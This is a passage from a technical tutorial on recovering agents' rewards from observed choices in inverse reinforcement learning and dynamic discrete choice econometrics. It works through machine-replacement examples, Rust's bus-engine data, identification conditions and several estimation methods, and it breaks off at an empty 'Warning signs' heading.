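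Their success supports much of the model. The forecast could have failed if parents traded off money against their children's time differently from the model, if they looked further or less far ahead than it assumed, or if the shocks did not follow the assumed distribution. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the analyst uses this distribution twice, first to estimate the payoffs and again to solve for behaviour in the new environment. For the machines, the shape of the distribution matters little. If the difference between the shocks is normal with the same variance, the one-period subsidy raises replacement to 15.7% and 60.9%, compared with 15.5% and 62.2% under Gumbel shocks.

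The success is much weaker evidence for any normalisation. Paying families for school attendance is close to adding a known amount to the payoff of one action, and is exactly that if an extra peso is worth the same to every family. Forecasts of the effects of such a change don't depend on the reference action. If owners responded to the permanent replacement subsidy by replacing 14.3% of new machines and 57.6% of worn ones, the analyst who set the payoff of replacing to 0 and the analyst who set the payoff of keeping to 0 would both have been exactly right. The result would count against the analyst who ignored the future and forecast 62.2% for worn machines, although it would take about 450 decisions about worn machines to put that forecast two standard errors from the observed rate.

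For the same reason, the choice of reference action can't be why a forecast for a known subsidy is wrong. In the earlier example with an unrecorded workload, the forecast for the rebate was wrong because additivity failed, and changing the reference action would not have corrected it.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang estimated readers' rewards in a model of serialised fiction, then used them to simulate different pricing policies. In these simulations, Rawat and Rust report, the platform earned more by charging for its most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. Free access can also increase later purchases by the readers most willing to pay, because it gets them through the weak episodes. A platform could test these forecasts by randomising which episodes sit behind the paywall, though a correct forecast of total revenue might still contain errors that cancel out, as McFadden's forecast for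 BART did.

To test the restriction itself, the analyst needs an outcome for which the equivalent reward functions predict different values, such as the replacement rate when machines wear faster. If owners then replaced 39% of worn machines, the data would support equal replacement costs, and if they replaced 57%, the analyst would have to accept that owners prefer worn machines.

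## Gathering data that determine more of the reward

If machines did start to wear out faster, the owners' response would both test the analyst's restriction and determine the reward up to an additive constant. Each record of choices determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Because shaping depends on the transition probabilities, records from two environments leave two different sets of candidate rewards, and only rewards in both sets are consistent with both records.

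Let E denote an expectation under the original transition probabilities and Ẽ one under the new ones. A reward that fits both records must differ from the true reward by shaping with some potential Φ under the original probabilities, and by shaping with some potential Ψ under the new ones. The two differences are the same, so

Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a] = Ψ(s) − β Ẽ[Ψ(s')|s,a] for every s and a.

This condition is linear in the two potentials. Setting both equal to the same constant c always solves it and adds (1 − β)c to every reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call two environments value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant potential, in which case the other is constant too. They prove that if two agents share a reward and act in value-distinguishing environments, at most one reward fits both records, up to an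 additive constant. Their agents value entropy, but Kang's equivalence result extends the theorem to agents with Gumbel shocks. The analyst has to know both sets of transition probabilities, the shock scale and the discount factors, which may differ between the agents.

### Machines that always wear out

Suppose the analyst also observes the owners in a setting where a new machine, if kept, is always worn next period. Write n and w for the values of Φ at new and worn, and ñ and w̃ for those of Ψ. With β = 0.9, the four state-action pairs give

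keep new: 0.55n − 0.45w = ñ − 0.9w̃

replace new: 0.1n = 0.1ñ

keep worn: 0.1w = 0.1w̃

replace worn: w − 0.9n = w̃ − 0.9ñ.

The equations for replacing a new machine and keeping a worn one make the two potentials equal. The equation for keeping a new machine then reduces to 0.45w = 0.45n, so the potential is constant and shaping adds 0.1n to every reward. The equation for replacing a worn machine holds automatically.

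The analyst can find the rewards in the same way. Suppose that owners in the new setting replace 12.8% of new machines and 39.1% of worn ones. Let V and Ṽ be the state values in the two settings. Each reward must come out the same from either record, so for replacing a new machine

log 0.1 + 0.1 V(new) = log 0.128 + 0.1 Ṽ(new),

which gives V(new) − Ṽ(new) = 2.469. The equation for keeping a worn machine similarly gives V(worn) − Ṽ(worn) = 10 log(0.609/0.5) = 1.972. Substituting both into the equation for keeping a new machine,

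0.45 [V(new) − V(worn)] = log(0.9/0.872) + 2.469 − 0.9 × 1.972 = 0.725.

A new machine is therefore worth 1.61 more than a worn one, the same gap that equal replacement costs imply. The analyst can now infer from the data that the costs are equal instead of having to assume it.

The remaining equation provides a test, since 1.972 − 0.9 × 2.469 = −0.250 should equal log(0.391/0.5) = −0.246. The two values agree apart from rounding. A large discrepancy would mean that the owners' rewards, or something else the analyst assumed was the same in both settings, had changed.

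### Rank conditions for several environments

One changed transition was enough because only one gap between state values was unknown. If every state has at least one action with the same transitions in both environments, the two potentials must be equal, and each state-action pair whose transitions did change requires E[Φ(s')|s,a] = Ẽ[Φ(s')|s,a]. With 90 states there are 89 gaps to find, so the transitions of at least 89 state-action pairs would have to change.

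*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the linear condition into a matrix rank condition that a computer can check. The matrix has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each unknown value of the two potentials. Two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. With three experts, the corresponding matrix needs rank 3|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the two-expert matrix always had the required rank of 35.

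Realistic problems often don't meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value, such as the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days raises the value of every plan by the same amount, however often it rains, because the agent can't influence the weather.

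This ambiguity is usually harmless for forecasting, for which Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition. Every reward that fits two experts yields an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if a record from that environment would not rule out any of those rewards. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must raise the matrix's rank by exactly |S|.

They apply this condition to a firm that chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that it can't influence. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward would require a rank of 799. Observing the firm under two levels of productivity risk gives a rank of only 552. But the weaker condition holds for a third environment with at least fifteen times as much risk, so the analyst can predict investment there. If the analyst also knows that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining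 capital and investment, the observations under the first two levels of risk determine the weights exactly.

### What a deadline adds

A fixed end date can take the place of a second environment, because behaviour changes as the end approaches even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose owners give up their machines after two periods and get nothing for them. With the rewards found by setting the reward for replacement to 0, they replace 8.9% of new machines in the first period. In the last period, they replace 5.1% of new machines and 19.0% of worn ones.

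Nothing follows the last period, so the log-odds of keeping a new machine in that period, 2.92, equal the current reward for keeping it minus that for replacing it. In the first period the log-odds are 2.33. The drop of 0.59 is 0.45 times the gap between the last-period state values, so the gap is 1.31. If replacing gives the same reward in both states, the last-period replacement shares imply a gap of log(0.190/0.051), which is also 1.31. Because the two figures match, the analyst can infer that replacing does give the same reward in both states.

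Cao and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues (2021) with a closely related result for deterministic transitions, a fixed horizon, a reward that doesn't change over time, and no payoff after the end. Whether the reward can be recovered depends on the graph of possible moves between states. Cao and colleagues generalise the result to any known final payoff. Suppose the agent can reach every other state from its initial state within d moves. If it can also stay in its initial state, a horizon of d + 1 periods is enough to recover the reward. If instead two cycles through the initial state have lengths R and R' with no common factor, d + RR' periods are enough.

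Cycle lengths matter in examples like the worker who alternates between day and night states. Every cycle in that example has an even length, so the worker can't change how many days remain before a deadline, and a deadline therefore doesn't help determine more of the reward.

With random transitions, Cao and colleagues require that every state be possible at the last decision. Each available sequence of actions also gives a vector of the expected discounted time spent in each state, and they require |S| of these vectors to be linearly independent. The machines satisfy both conditions when the horizon is two periods and the machine starts out new.

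### Why a rank condition is not enough

The rank condition either holds or fails, but choice shares estimated from a finite record always contain some error. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the condition holds and the analyst can still get the reward backwards.

An agent moves between states 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. Any increase satisfies the rank condition. But the agent's actions hardly affect the next state in either environment, so it chooses almost at random, and it would also choose almost at random if the reward in state 1 were −1.

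If the increase is one percentage point, the true reward predicts that the agent takes this action 49.8% of the time in state 0, and the opposite reward predicts 50.2%. An analyst would need about 50,000 decisions in state 0 to put two standard errors between them. The mistake is costly in a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in state 0 and never leaves state 1 once it gets there. A policy trained on the opposite reward mostly stays in state 0 and loses 4.81 on average, out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for the new environment has the agent staying in the wrong state. The figure of 4.81 is correct for the version described here.)

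Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The rewards that fit the choices observed in one environment form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. Small errors in the positions of two such sets move their intersection much further when the sets are nearly parallel than when they cross at a steep angle. The sets always share the direction that adds a constant to every reward, so the measure is the smallest angle between their remaining directions, called the second principal angle, θ.

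If both experts come within ε̂ of the best attainable value under the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward in any other environment loses at most a constant times ε̂/sin²(θ/2). The theorem assumes that every state is visited with at least some minimum probability. The constant can be very large, since it grows exponentially with 1/(1 − β) for entropy-regularised agents, so the angle is more useful for comparing possible experiments than for guaranteeing accuracy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses principal angles to construct sets of environments for its experiments.

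For the machines, θ is 12.4 degrees. If the chance of a kept new machine wearing out rose from 50% to only 60%, θ would be 3.0 degrees and the bound would be 17 times larger. The replacement rate for worn machines would then fall from 50% to 47.1%, instead of to 39.1%. With 474 decisions about worn machines, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the analyst could easily miss the smaller change.

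Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a simulated grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. With stronger winds, the angle was larger and the recovered reward worked better under a south wind. They also proved that a reward learned from a single expert works approximately in environments similar enough to the original.

Transition probabilities usually have to be estimated too, and a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from failing the condition. (They call it an eigenvalue, but the matrix generally isn't square.) If the estimated transition matrix for each action is within ε of the true one, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever this value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor.

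### The discount factor

These calculations take β as known, and a single environment can't reveal it if the reward is unrestricted. Even fixing the reward of replacement at 0 doesn't help. V(new) − V(worn) is then 1.609 whatever β is, and the rewards are

r(new, keep) = 2.197 + 0.805β

r(worn, keep) = 1.609β.

If β = 0, the reward for keeping a machine is 2.197 when it is new and 0 when it is worn. If β = 0.9, the rewards are 2.921 and 1.448. Both versions fit the observed choices perfectly, but wear reduces the per-period reward for keeping a machine by 2.20 in the first and by only 1.47 in the second. An owner with β = 0 also wouldn't react to faster wear.

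The response to faster wear therefore contains information about β. Replacing 0.9 with β in the earlier equations and eliminating the state values gives

β = (B − C)/(A − C),

where A = log(0.128/0.1), B = log(0.609/0.5) and C = log(0.391/0.5). The result is 0.90. The equation that served as a test now determines the discount factor, so the analyst can no longer use it to check whether the rewards stayed the same.

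However, the estimate is sensitive to sampling error. If the replacement rate for new machines under fast wear were 13.8% instead of 12.8%, the same formula would give 0.78. That difference is smaller than the rate's standard error, which is 1.5 percentage points with 526 decisions about new machines.

Assuming that rewards stay the same while wear changes is another exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord show that a single exclusion restriction gives an equation in which β is the only unknown, but that the equation can have more than one solution.

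Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters*, instead restrict the reward to a known function plus a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action. They show that the data then generically identify both β and the weights. For each trial value of β, a linear calculation gives the best weights, so the computer has to search only over β. The identification of β doesn't depend on how the analyst normalises the payoffs.

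The sum must have few enough terms that it cannot fit the data exactly at every β. A model with one replacement cost and one cost of wear fits the two machine shares at every β. The approach can work with more states, but the estimate of β then depends on the assumed form. If running costs rise faster with mileage than the formula allows, the estimated β may compensate for the error.

Komarova and colleagues applied the method to the American cement industry, where firms decide whether to enter and how much capacity to build. They estimated the discount factor β, a fixed operating cost and 25 costs of changing capacity, and report reasonable precision for β. They also show that some combinations of such costs, for example the entry cost minus the scrap value on exit, can be calculated from choice probabilities without knowing β.

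Agents with different discount factors can also help, even in the same environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant from two experts who share it but have different, known discount factors, provided the actions differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, stacking the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1.

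The machines meet this condition. The choices of an owner known to have β = 0 would reveal the difference in current reward between keeping and replacing a machine, just as choices in the last period before a deadline do. But if neither discount factor is known, four choice shares are too few to determine the five unknowns, which are three reward differences and two discount factors.

### Finding variation that leaves rewards alone

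The best data for recovering rewards come from settings where the same actions lead to different states but earn the same rewards. A known subsidy doesn't provide such data, because all the candidate reward functions imply the same response to it. A change in the weather does so only if it changes which states the agent's actions lead to.

Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, describe two suitable sources. One is a recorded variable that affects transitions but not rewards, such as a workshop's dampness if it only speeds up wear. The other is a change in transitions over time while rewards stay fixed. Each has a rank condition that depends on transition probabilities, not choices, so an analyst can check it before collecting any choice data. When transitions change over time, agents may anticipate further changes, but the analyst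 doesn't have to model what they expect to happen after the record ends. In an example with two actions, one with a known reward, Arcidiacono and Miller treat the state values at the end of the record as unknowns and solve for them, up to a constant, together with the other action's rewards.

Suppose a manufacturer assigns owners by lottery to one of two grades of bearing and tells them how fast each grade wears. The lottery ensures that the two groups have similar preferences on average, whereas owners of damp and dry workshops might have different preferences. But the lottery doesn't ensure that the bearings affect only wear. If the faster-wearing grade also makes new machines run slightly worse, reducing the payoff from keeping one by 0.2, the analyst will infer that a new machine is worth 2.05 more than a worn one, when the true figure is 1.61. The analyst will wrongly conclude that worn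 machines cost 0.44 more to replace than new ones.

The leftover equation doesn't reveal this error, because it doesn't involve keeping a new machine. Faster wear lowers the value of keeping a new machine, just as a lower payoff from keeping it would, so the analyst can't tell the two apart from choices alone. The analyst has to rule out the change in payoff by other means, such as measuring the output and energy use of new machines with each grade.

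A third grade would also help. If it had a 75% chance of wearing out a new machine and reduced the payoff by the same 0.2, comparing it with the original grade would give a gap of 2.50 instead of 2.05, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. But if the loss of payoff were proportional to the increase in wear, both comparisons would give the same wrong answer.

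## Estimating the reward from a finite sample

Most of the calculations so far treat the choice shares as exact, but an analyst only has counts. A record of 1,000 machine-periods contains about 53 replacements of new machines and 237 of worn ones. If a replacement costs 2 in both states, the running cost of a worn machine is

2 + 0.9 log p(new) + 0.1 log p(worn) − log(1 − p(worn)),

where p(new) and p(worn) are the replacement shares. With shares of 10% and 50% this gives 0.55, and the standard error is 0.13. About 84% of the sampling variance comes from p(new), because the formula contains its logarithm and only 53 events determine it.

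With two states, the analyst can put the observed choice shares directly into the formula. But with 90 mileage intervals, or millions of states, many state-action pairs have no observations. The methods below therefore pool information across states. They differ mainly in how much of the agent's problem they have to solve.

### Nested fixed point

Rust's nested fixed point method has four steps:

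1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded moves between states.
2. Pick trial values for the reward parameters and solve the soft Bellman equation.
3. Turn the action values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, and multiply together the probabilities of the recorded choices.
4. Adjust the parameters and return to step 2, until the likelihood stops rising.

Conditional independence lets the analyst do step 1 separately and keeps the shocks out of the state in step 2. Additive Gumbel shocks give the log-sum and the softmax rule.

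Estimation is computationally demanding because it requires solving the Bellman equation again for every trial. Solving it by repeated substitution is slow when the agent is patient. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, each step removes only 0.01% of the remaining error, so each further decimal place can take about 23,000 steps. Rust used Newton's method, which solves a linear approximation to the equation and needed only two steps. On an IBM PC, computing the likelihood and its derivatives once took about four minutes, including one minute to solve the Bellman equation.

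*Rust (1987) Part 1*, a course note, programs the two loops in a few lines of code. Its inner loop uses repeated substitution and stops when no value changes by more than 0.01 in a step. At this discount factor, the values can still be about 100 away from the solution when it stops. But the error is nearly the same in every state, so it cancels from the choice probabilities, and the note's estimates of 2.7 and 9.8 are close to Rust's 2.63 and 9.76.

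Su and Judd avoid the inner loop by treating the state values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint on the search. The equation then has to hold only at the end of the search, but it adds one constraint for every state.

### The bus engines

Harold Zurcher, the superintendent in Rust's study, ran maintenance at the Madison bus company in Wisconsin. He supplied monthly odometer readings and a maintenance diary for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 most recently acquired buses, which gave 8,156 bus-months and only 60 engine replacements.

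The state is mileage since the last replacement, in 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Rust fixed the discount factor, the mean and variance of the shocks, and the cost of running an engine with no mileage, which he set to zero. He estimated the replacement cost, the rate at which monthly running costs rise with mileage, and the mileage probabilities. His preferred running-cost functions were a straight line and a square root. These are the estimates for the straight line with a discount factor of 0.9999, with standard errors in brackets:

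| | Newer buses (1979–83) | 1975 buses | All 104 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus-months | 3,864 | 4,292 | 8,156 |
| Replacement cost, in units of the shock scale | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) | 9.76 (1.23) |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, in thousandths of the shock scale | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) | 2.63 (0.62) |
| Chance of staying in the same mileage interval | 30.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
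| Chance of moving up one interval | 68.8% | 59.5% | 63.9% |

Rust converted these to dollars using the company's recorded cost of $9,499 for replacing a newer bus's engine. One unit of the shock scale is worth $810, and running costs rise by $3.91 a month for every 5,000 miles. (Rust printed $3.75, which doesn't follow from his table.) An engine with 300,000 miles on it costs about $235 a month more to run than a new one. The standard deviation of each monthly shock is about $1,040, so the unrecorded factors vary much more than the cost Rust was trying to measure. The conversion assumes that the accounting cost is the whole cost of a replacement to Zurcher.

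Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the 1975 buses, although each replacement cost about 25% more. Rust's explanation, based on his estimates, was that running costs rise more than twice as fast on the newer buses, by $3.91 compared with $1.71. This is plausible, but the two slopes in the table differ by only 1.3 standard errors, so the data don't firmly establish it.

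Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. For all the buses together, the model fit worse with a discount factor of zero (the likelihood ratio statistic was 12.8). If Zurcher were myopic, a statistic that large would occur by chance in about one in 3,000 samples. The statistics for the newer and the 1975 buses separately were 4.8 and 3.7, which are borderline. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in the data processing and obtained essentially the same p-values.

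But the evidence against myopia depends on the cost function. When Rust replaced the linear cost function with a cubic, the difference in fit nearly vanished. When he let costs vary freely with mileage, it vanished completely, as it must when the reward is unrestricted. The better argument for a high discount factor is that the myopic model implies absurdly high running costs, which rise by $126 a month for every 5,000 miles and reach about $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles.

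Rust tested conditional independence by adding the previous month's decision to the choice model, where it should have no effect if the assumption holds. He found no significant effect for the 1975 buses, but he rejected the assumption at the 0.5% level for the newer ones. He suspected that lasting differences among the buses were the reason. If he was right, the estimates for the newer buses mix several cost functions, much as the pooled estimates for quick and slow replacers did in an earlier example.

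### Two-step estimation

Hotz and Miller's method avoids solving the agent's problem by taking the agent's future behaviour from the data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a). The first step estimates the choice probabilities π̂ and the transition probabilities. The analyst then calculates two totals for each state and action:

X(s,a) = f(s,a) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) Σ_b π̂(b|s') X(s',b)

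e(s,a) = β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) Σ_b π̂(b|s') [ −σ log π̂(b|s') + e(s',b) ].

X is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a now and then follows π̂. The second total, e, is the expected discounted value of the later shocks, since a chosen action's shock averages −σ log π̂. The action value is therefore

Q(s,a) = θ·X(s,a) + e(s,a).

The unknown weights enter linearly, so the second step is an ordinary logit model with e added to each option's value as a known term. The analyst solves the linear equations for X and e only once, regardless of how many values of θ the search covers.

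For the machines, let K be the cost of a replacement and c the cost of running a worn machine, and let keeping a new one cost nothing. The recorded shares then give these log-odds of keeping:

new machine: 0.812K − 0.236c + 0.173

worn machine: 0.623K − 1.471c + 0.347.

The coefficient on c in the second line is larger than 1 because an owner who keeps a worn machine now will, on average, also run a worn machine more often later. Setting the log-odds to their recorded values, 2.197 and 0, gives K = 2.92 and c = 1.47, the same values these assumptions gave earlier. With two parameters and two shares, the nested fixed point method gives the same answer.

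**Noisy first steps.** Suppose the analyst smooths the shares too much in the first step and gets 15% and 45% instead of 10% and 50%. If the second step still uses the recorded choices, the estimates are almost unchanged, at K = 2.92 and c = 1.48. Small mistakes about the agent's policy have very little effect on the calculated values because the policy maximises the total of rewards and shocks, and a function is flat near its maximum.

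A popular shortcut lacks this protection. When replacement costs the same in both states, the analyst can compute the gap between the two state values directly from the shares, as log p(worn) − log p(new), without solving for X and e. With the smoothed shares, this gap falls from 1.61 to 1.10, and the estimates become K = 2.69 and c = 1.70. The shortcut is fast, but errors in the first step carry over directly to the estimates, and the logarithm magnifies errors most when the action is rare.

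**Rare actions.** With 60 replacements spread over 90 mileage intervals, at least 30 of the intervals in Rust's data contain none. The raw replacement share in those intervals is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Analysts can avoid this by assuming that the share changes smoothly with mileage, or by adding a small number to each count, but the assumption or the number added can then determine the answer. Suppose that none of 100 owners replaced a new machine. Adding half an observation to each count gives a share of 0.50%, and adding a whole one gives 0.98%. In the formula at the start of this section, that difference changes the running cost of a worn machine by 0.61.

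Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, warn that two-step estimates can be substantially biased in finite samples when the first step is poor, which is likely with many states. Aguirregabiria and Mira's remedy is to compute the choice probabilities that the estimated reward implies, use them in place of π̂, and estimate again. If the first step ignored the machine's condition and used the overall replacement rate of 29%, the first round would give K = 2.90 and c = 1.50, and the second would give K = 2.92 and c = 1.47. With many states it can take more rounds, and each requires new totals, so some of the saving in computation is lost.

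### Matching feature totals

Maximum causal entropy estimation compares how often features occur in the data with how often they would occur under a trial reward. Its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, follows from the softmax rule. With σ = 1,

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s')|s,a] − V(s).

Weight the decision in period t by βᵗ, add up over an infinite trajectory, and take the average over the agent's trajectories. As in potential shaping, the values of later states cancel in pairs, which leaves

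E[ Σₜ βᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − E[V(s₀)].

When the reward is linear, the derivative of the first term with respect to θ is the observed discounted total of each feature. The derivative of V(s₀) is the discounted total that the trial reward predicts. (The trial reward's policy changes with θ as well, but it already maximises reward plus entropy, so this has no first-order effect.) The gradient is therefore

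observed feature totals − predicted feature totals.

Suppose the trial values are K = 2 and c = 1. Starting from a new machine, the model predicts a discounted total of 2.99 replacements and 2.17 periods of running a worn machine. The recorded shares imply 2.70 and 2.12. The model predicts too much of both, so the analyst should raise both costs, mainly the replacement cost.

The difference between observed and predicted totals is a likelihood gradient only if the likelihood discounts each decision by βᵗ, as in Zeng and colleagues' derivation. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which Rust used, gives every decision the same weight. Its gradient also compares observed and predicted totals, but it makes a new prediction from each recorded state, covering only what follows that decision. Both versions recover the right parameters from unlimited data if the model is correct, but the discounted version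 uses a long record less efficiently. With β = 0.9, a hundred consecutive decisions carry roughly as much information as 19 equally weighted ones.

A second difference arises because the derivation uses the expected next value, while the totals observed in a finite sample also depend on luck in the transitions. Suppose the shares are exactly 10% and 50%, but 55% of kept new machines wore out. (With 100 such machines, this is one standard error above the true rate of 50%.) If the analyst predicts the totals with the true rate, matching them gives K = 2.42 and c = 1.19. Ordinary maximum likelihood with the same rate still gives 2.92 and 1.47, because it takes the recorded states as given. Zeng and colleagues argue that their objective approximates the expected likelihood better than its direct sample version does, but the ordinary likelihood seems safer for recovering these costs. An analyst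 who matches totals can remove most of the error by predicting them with the sample's wear rate, which gives 2.99 and 1.55.

The discounted objective has the advantage of being concave when rewards are linear, so a search that keeps moving uphill will reach the best fit. The ordinary likelihood need not be concave, and Zeng and colleagues say it isn't for one group of Rust's buses.

Computing the predicted totals still requires finding the policy for each trial reward. Zeng and colleagues reduce this work by improving the policy once, adjusting the reward once, and repeating. Their method needs known transitions or a simulator. They tried it on the test described earlier, in which a four-legged robot loses the use of two legs. A policy trained on their recovered reward scored 188, compared with 130 for Fu and colleagues' method and 320 for the true reward.

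### Large state spaces

All of these methods need transition probabilities or a simulator. If ten recorded variables take 20 values each, there are about 10 trillion states, and no dataset is large enough to estimate transition frequencies for all of them. Machine-learning methods for large problems work directly with recorded transitions (s, a, s') and approximate Q or V with a flexible function such as a neural network.

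The natural way to fit such a function is to make the temporal-difference error small. For a recorded transition this error is

δ = r(s,a) + βV(s') − Q(s,a).

The Bellman equation requires δ to average zero for every state and action, but an average of squares also includes a variance:

E[δ²|s,a] = ( E[δ|s,a] )² + β² Var[V(s')|s,a].

The first term on the right is the squared error in the Bellman equation, which the analyst wants to eliminate. The second is the spread of the next state's value, which depends on V and doesn't shrink with more data. Minimising the average of δ² therefore favours value functions that assign similar values to all the possible next states.

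The bias can be large even when everything else is exact. Suppose the analyst knows the choice shares and the rewards for keeping, which are 2.92 for a new machine and 1.45 for a worn one if the reward for replacing is 0. The analyst then chooses the two state values that minimise the average squared error over the decisions to keep. The estimated gap in value between a new and a worn machine is 0.53, but the true gap is 1.61. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the reward for replacing is 1.07 higher for a worn machine than for a new one. The bias comes from the new machines, which may or may not wear out. If the next state is certain, as it is after a replacement, the variance term is zero.

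**Temporal-difference estimators.** Adusumilli and Eckardt adapted two reinforcement learning methods to estimate the totals X and e in the two-step procedure. The first approximates each total by a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action. Instead of squaring the temporal-difference errors, it picks weights that make them uncorrelated with each function across the record, so luck in the next state averages out. In the machine example, with one function for each state, δ must average zero in each state, which gives the correct gap of 1.61. The second method, approximate value iteration, fits any prediction model to f(s,a) + βX(s',a'), using the recorded next action a', then updates the target and fits again.

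Neither method requires transition probabilities, and the first reduces to solving linear equations. The analyst then estimates θ by logit as before. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that the first method has convergence guarantees only for linear approximations, and that repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data. If the chosen functions can't represent the true totals, the first method converges to an approximation that more data will not improve.

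**The min-max method.** Kang and colleagues keep the squared error and subtract the variance. They introduce a second function ζ(s,a), which estimates the expected value of the next state, and choose Q to minimise the average over the record of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a is the reference action] × { δ² − β² (V(s') − ζ(s,a))² }.

The first term measures how well Q fits the observed choices. The second applies the Bellman equation to the reference action, whose reward the analyst knows. When ζ equals the true expected value, the subtracted term equals the unwanted variance on average. If ζ is wrong, the subtracted term is too large on average, so the best ζ maximises the whole expression. The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q, then calculates the reward as Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a). During training, ζ has to track changes in V, because otherwise the algorithm can lower the objective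 by moving V away from ζ.

Kang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true Q, with a statistical error inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The proof assumes that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q, and that the parameters can adjust a function's values at different observed points independently enough. They show that very wide neural networks can meet the second condition.

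The simulation is a version of the bus problem with 20 mileage levels. Running costs are 1 per level, a replacement costs 5, the discount factor is 0.95, and each bus is observed for 100 periods. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated reward. Of the three methods, only maximum likelihood was given the transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. Behavioural cloning fits only the choices and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

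| Buses | Maximum likelihood | Min-max | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.44% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.52% | 72.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.12% | 46.5% |

Surprisingly, the neural network beat maximum likelihood even though maximum likelihood used the correct two-parameter model. Kang and colleagues say this is because the data are concentrated at low mileages, where the network does best. The error measure weights each state by how often it occurs, so accuracy at low mileages counts most. In one set of estimates from 1,000 buses, maximum likelihood overstated the running cost by 1.2% at every mileage. The network was almost exact at the lowest mileage but understated the cost by 6.4% at the tenth level. The min-max method also starts from the known reward of the reference action, which may explain part of its advantage. The results are good evidence that the method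 works when transitions are unknown, but not that it is more accurate than maximum likelihood with a correctly specified model.

The more important test added irrelevant variables, each with about 20 possible values, to the state. With 1,000 buses, the min-max method's error was 1.24% with two such variables, 2.51% with five, 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. A rival method that groups similar states had errors of 1.79% with two and 2.77% with five, and gave no results for 20 or more. The test redrew the irrelevant variables independently every period. Real variables tend to persist and move together, which would make it harder to tell which ones matter.

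### Confidence intervals with flexible models

Neural networks and other flexible estimators accept some bias to reduce noise, and that bias can carry over to the estimated reward. An ordinary standard error doesn't account for it, so the confidence interval can be centred in the wrong place. Van der Laan and colleagues correct the estimate for this bias before calculating the interval.

The machines show the idea. Suppose a flexible model oversmooths the replacement shares to 15% and 45%. Putting these into the formula for the running cost of a worn machine gives 0.81, when the recorded shares give 0.55. The analyst can work out how sensitive the formula is to each share. At the smoothed values, the cost rises by 6.00 per unit of p(new) and by 2.04 per unit of p(worn). The record shows that the model's shares are off by −0.05 and +0.05 on average, so the correction is

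6.00 × (−0.05) + 2.04 × 0.05 = −0.20.

The corrected cost is 0.61, which reduces the error from 0.26 to 0.06. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the formula, and it shrinks much faster than the model's own error as the model improves.

With many states, the correction is the average, over all recorded decisions, of a weighted difference between the action taken and its predicted probability. The weight depends on how strongly the quantity of interest responds to the choice probability in that state, and on how often the state occurs. A similar term corrects for errors in the estimated transitions, using the difference between the next state's value and its predicted average. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to adapt weights already derived for problems with observed rewards, and how to change them when the analyst normalises the reward. Their method covers the value of a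 given policy, the value after the agent re-optimises over a smaller set of actions, and the coefficients of a normalised reward.

The spread of the individual contributions gives the standard error. In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance without further assumptions. These results require the errors of the flexible estimates to shrink fast enough, typically faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Every action must also have a probability above some positive minimum in every state.

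For 1,000 machine-periods, the 95% interval for the running cost of a worn machine is about 0.30 to 0.80. This interval covers only sampling error, because Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor and the shock scale as known and keep the softmax rule. In an earlier example, doubling the shock scale for new machines turned this cost into a gain of 1.52, far outside the interval.

### Warning signs

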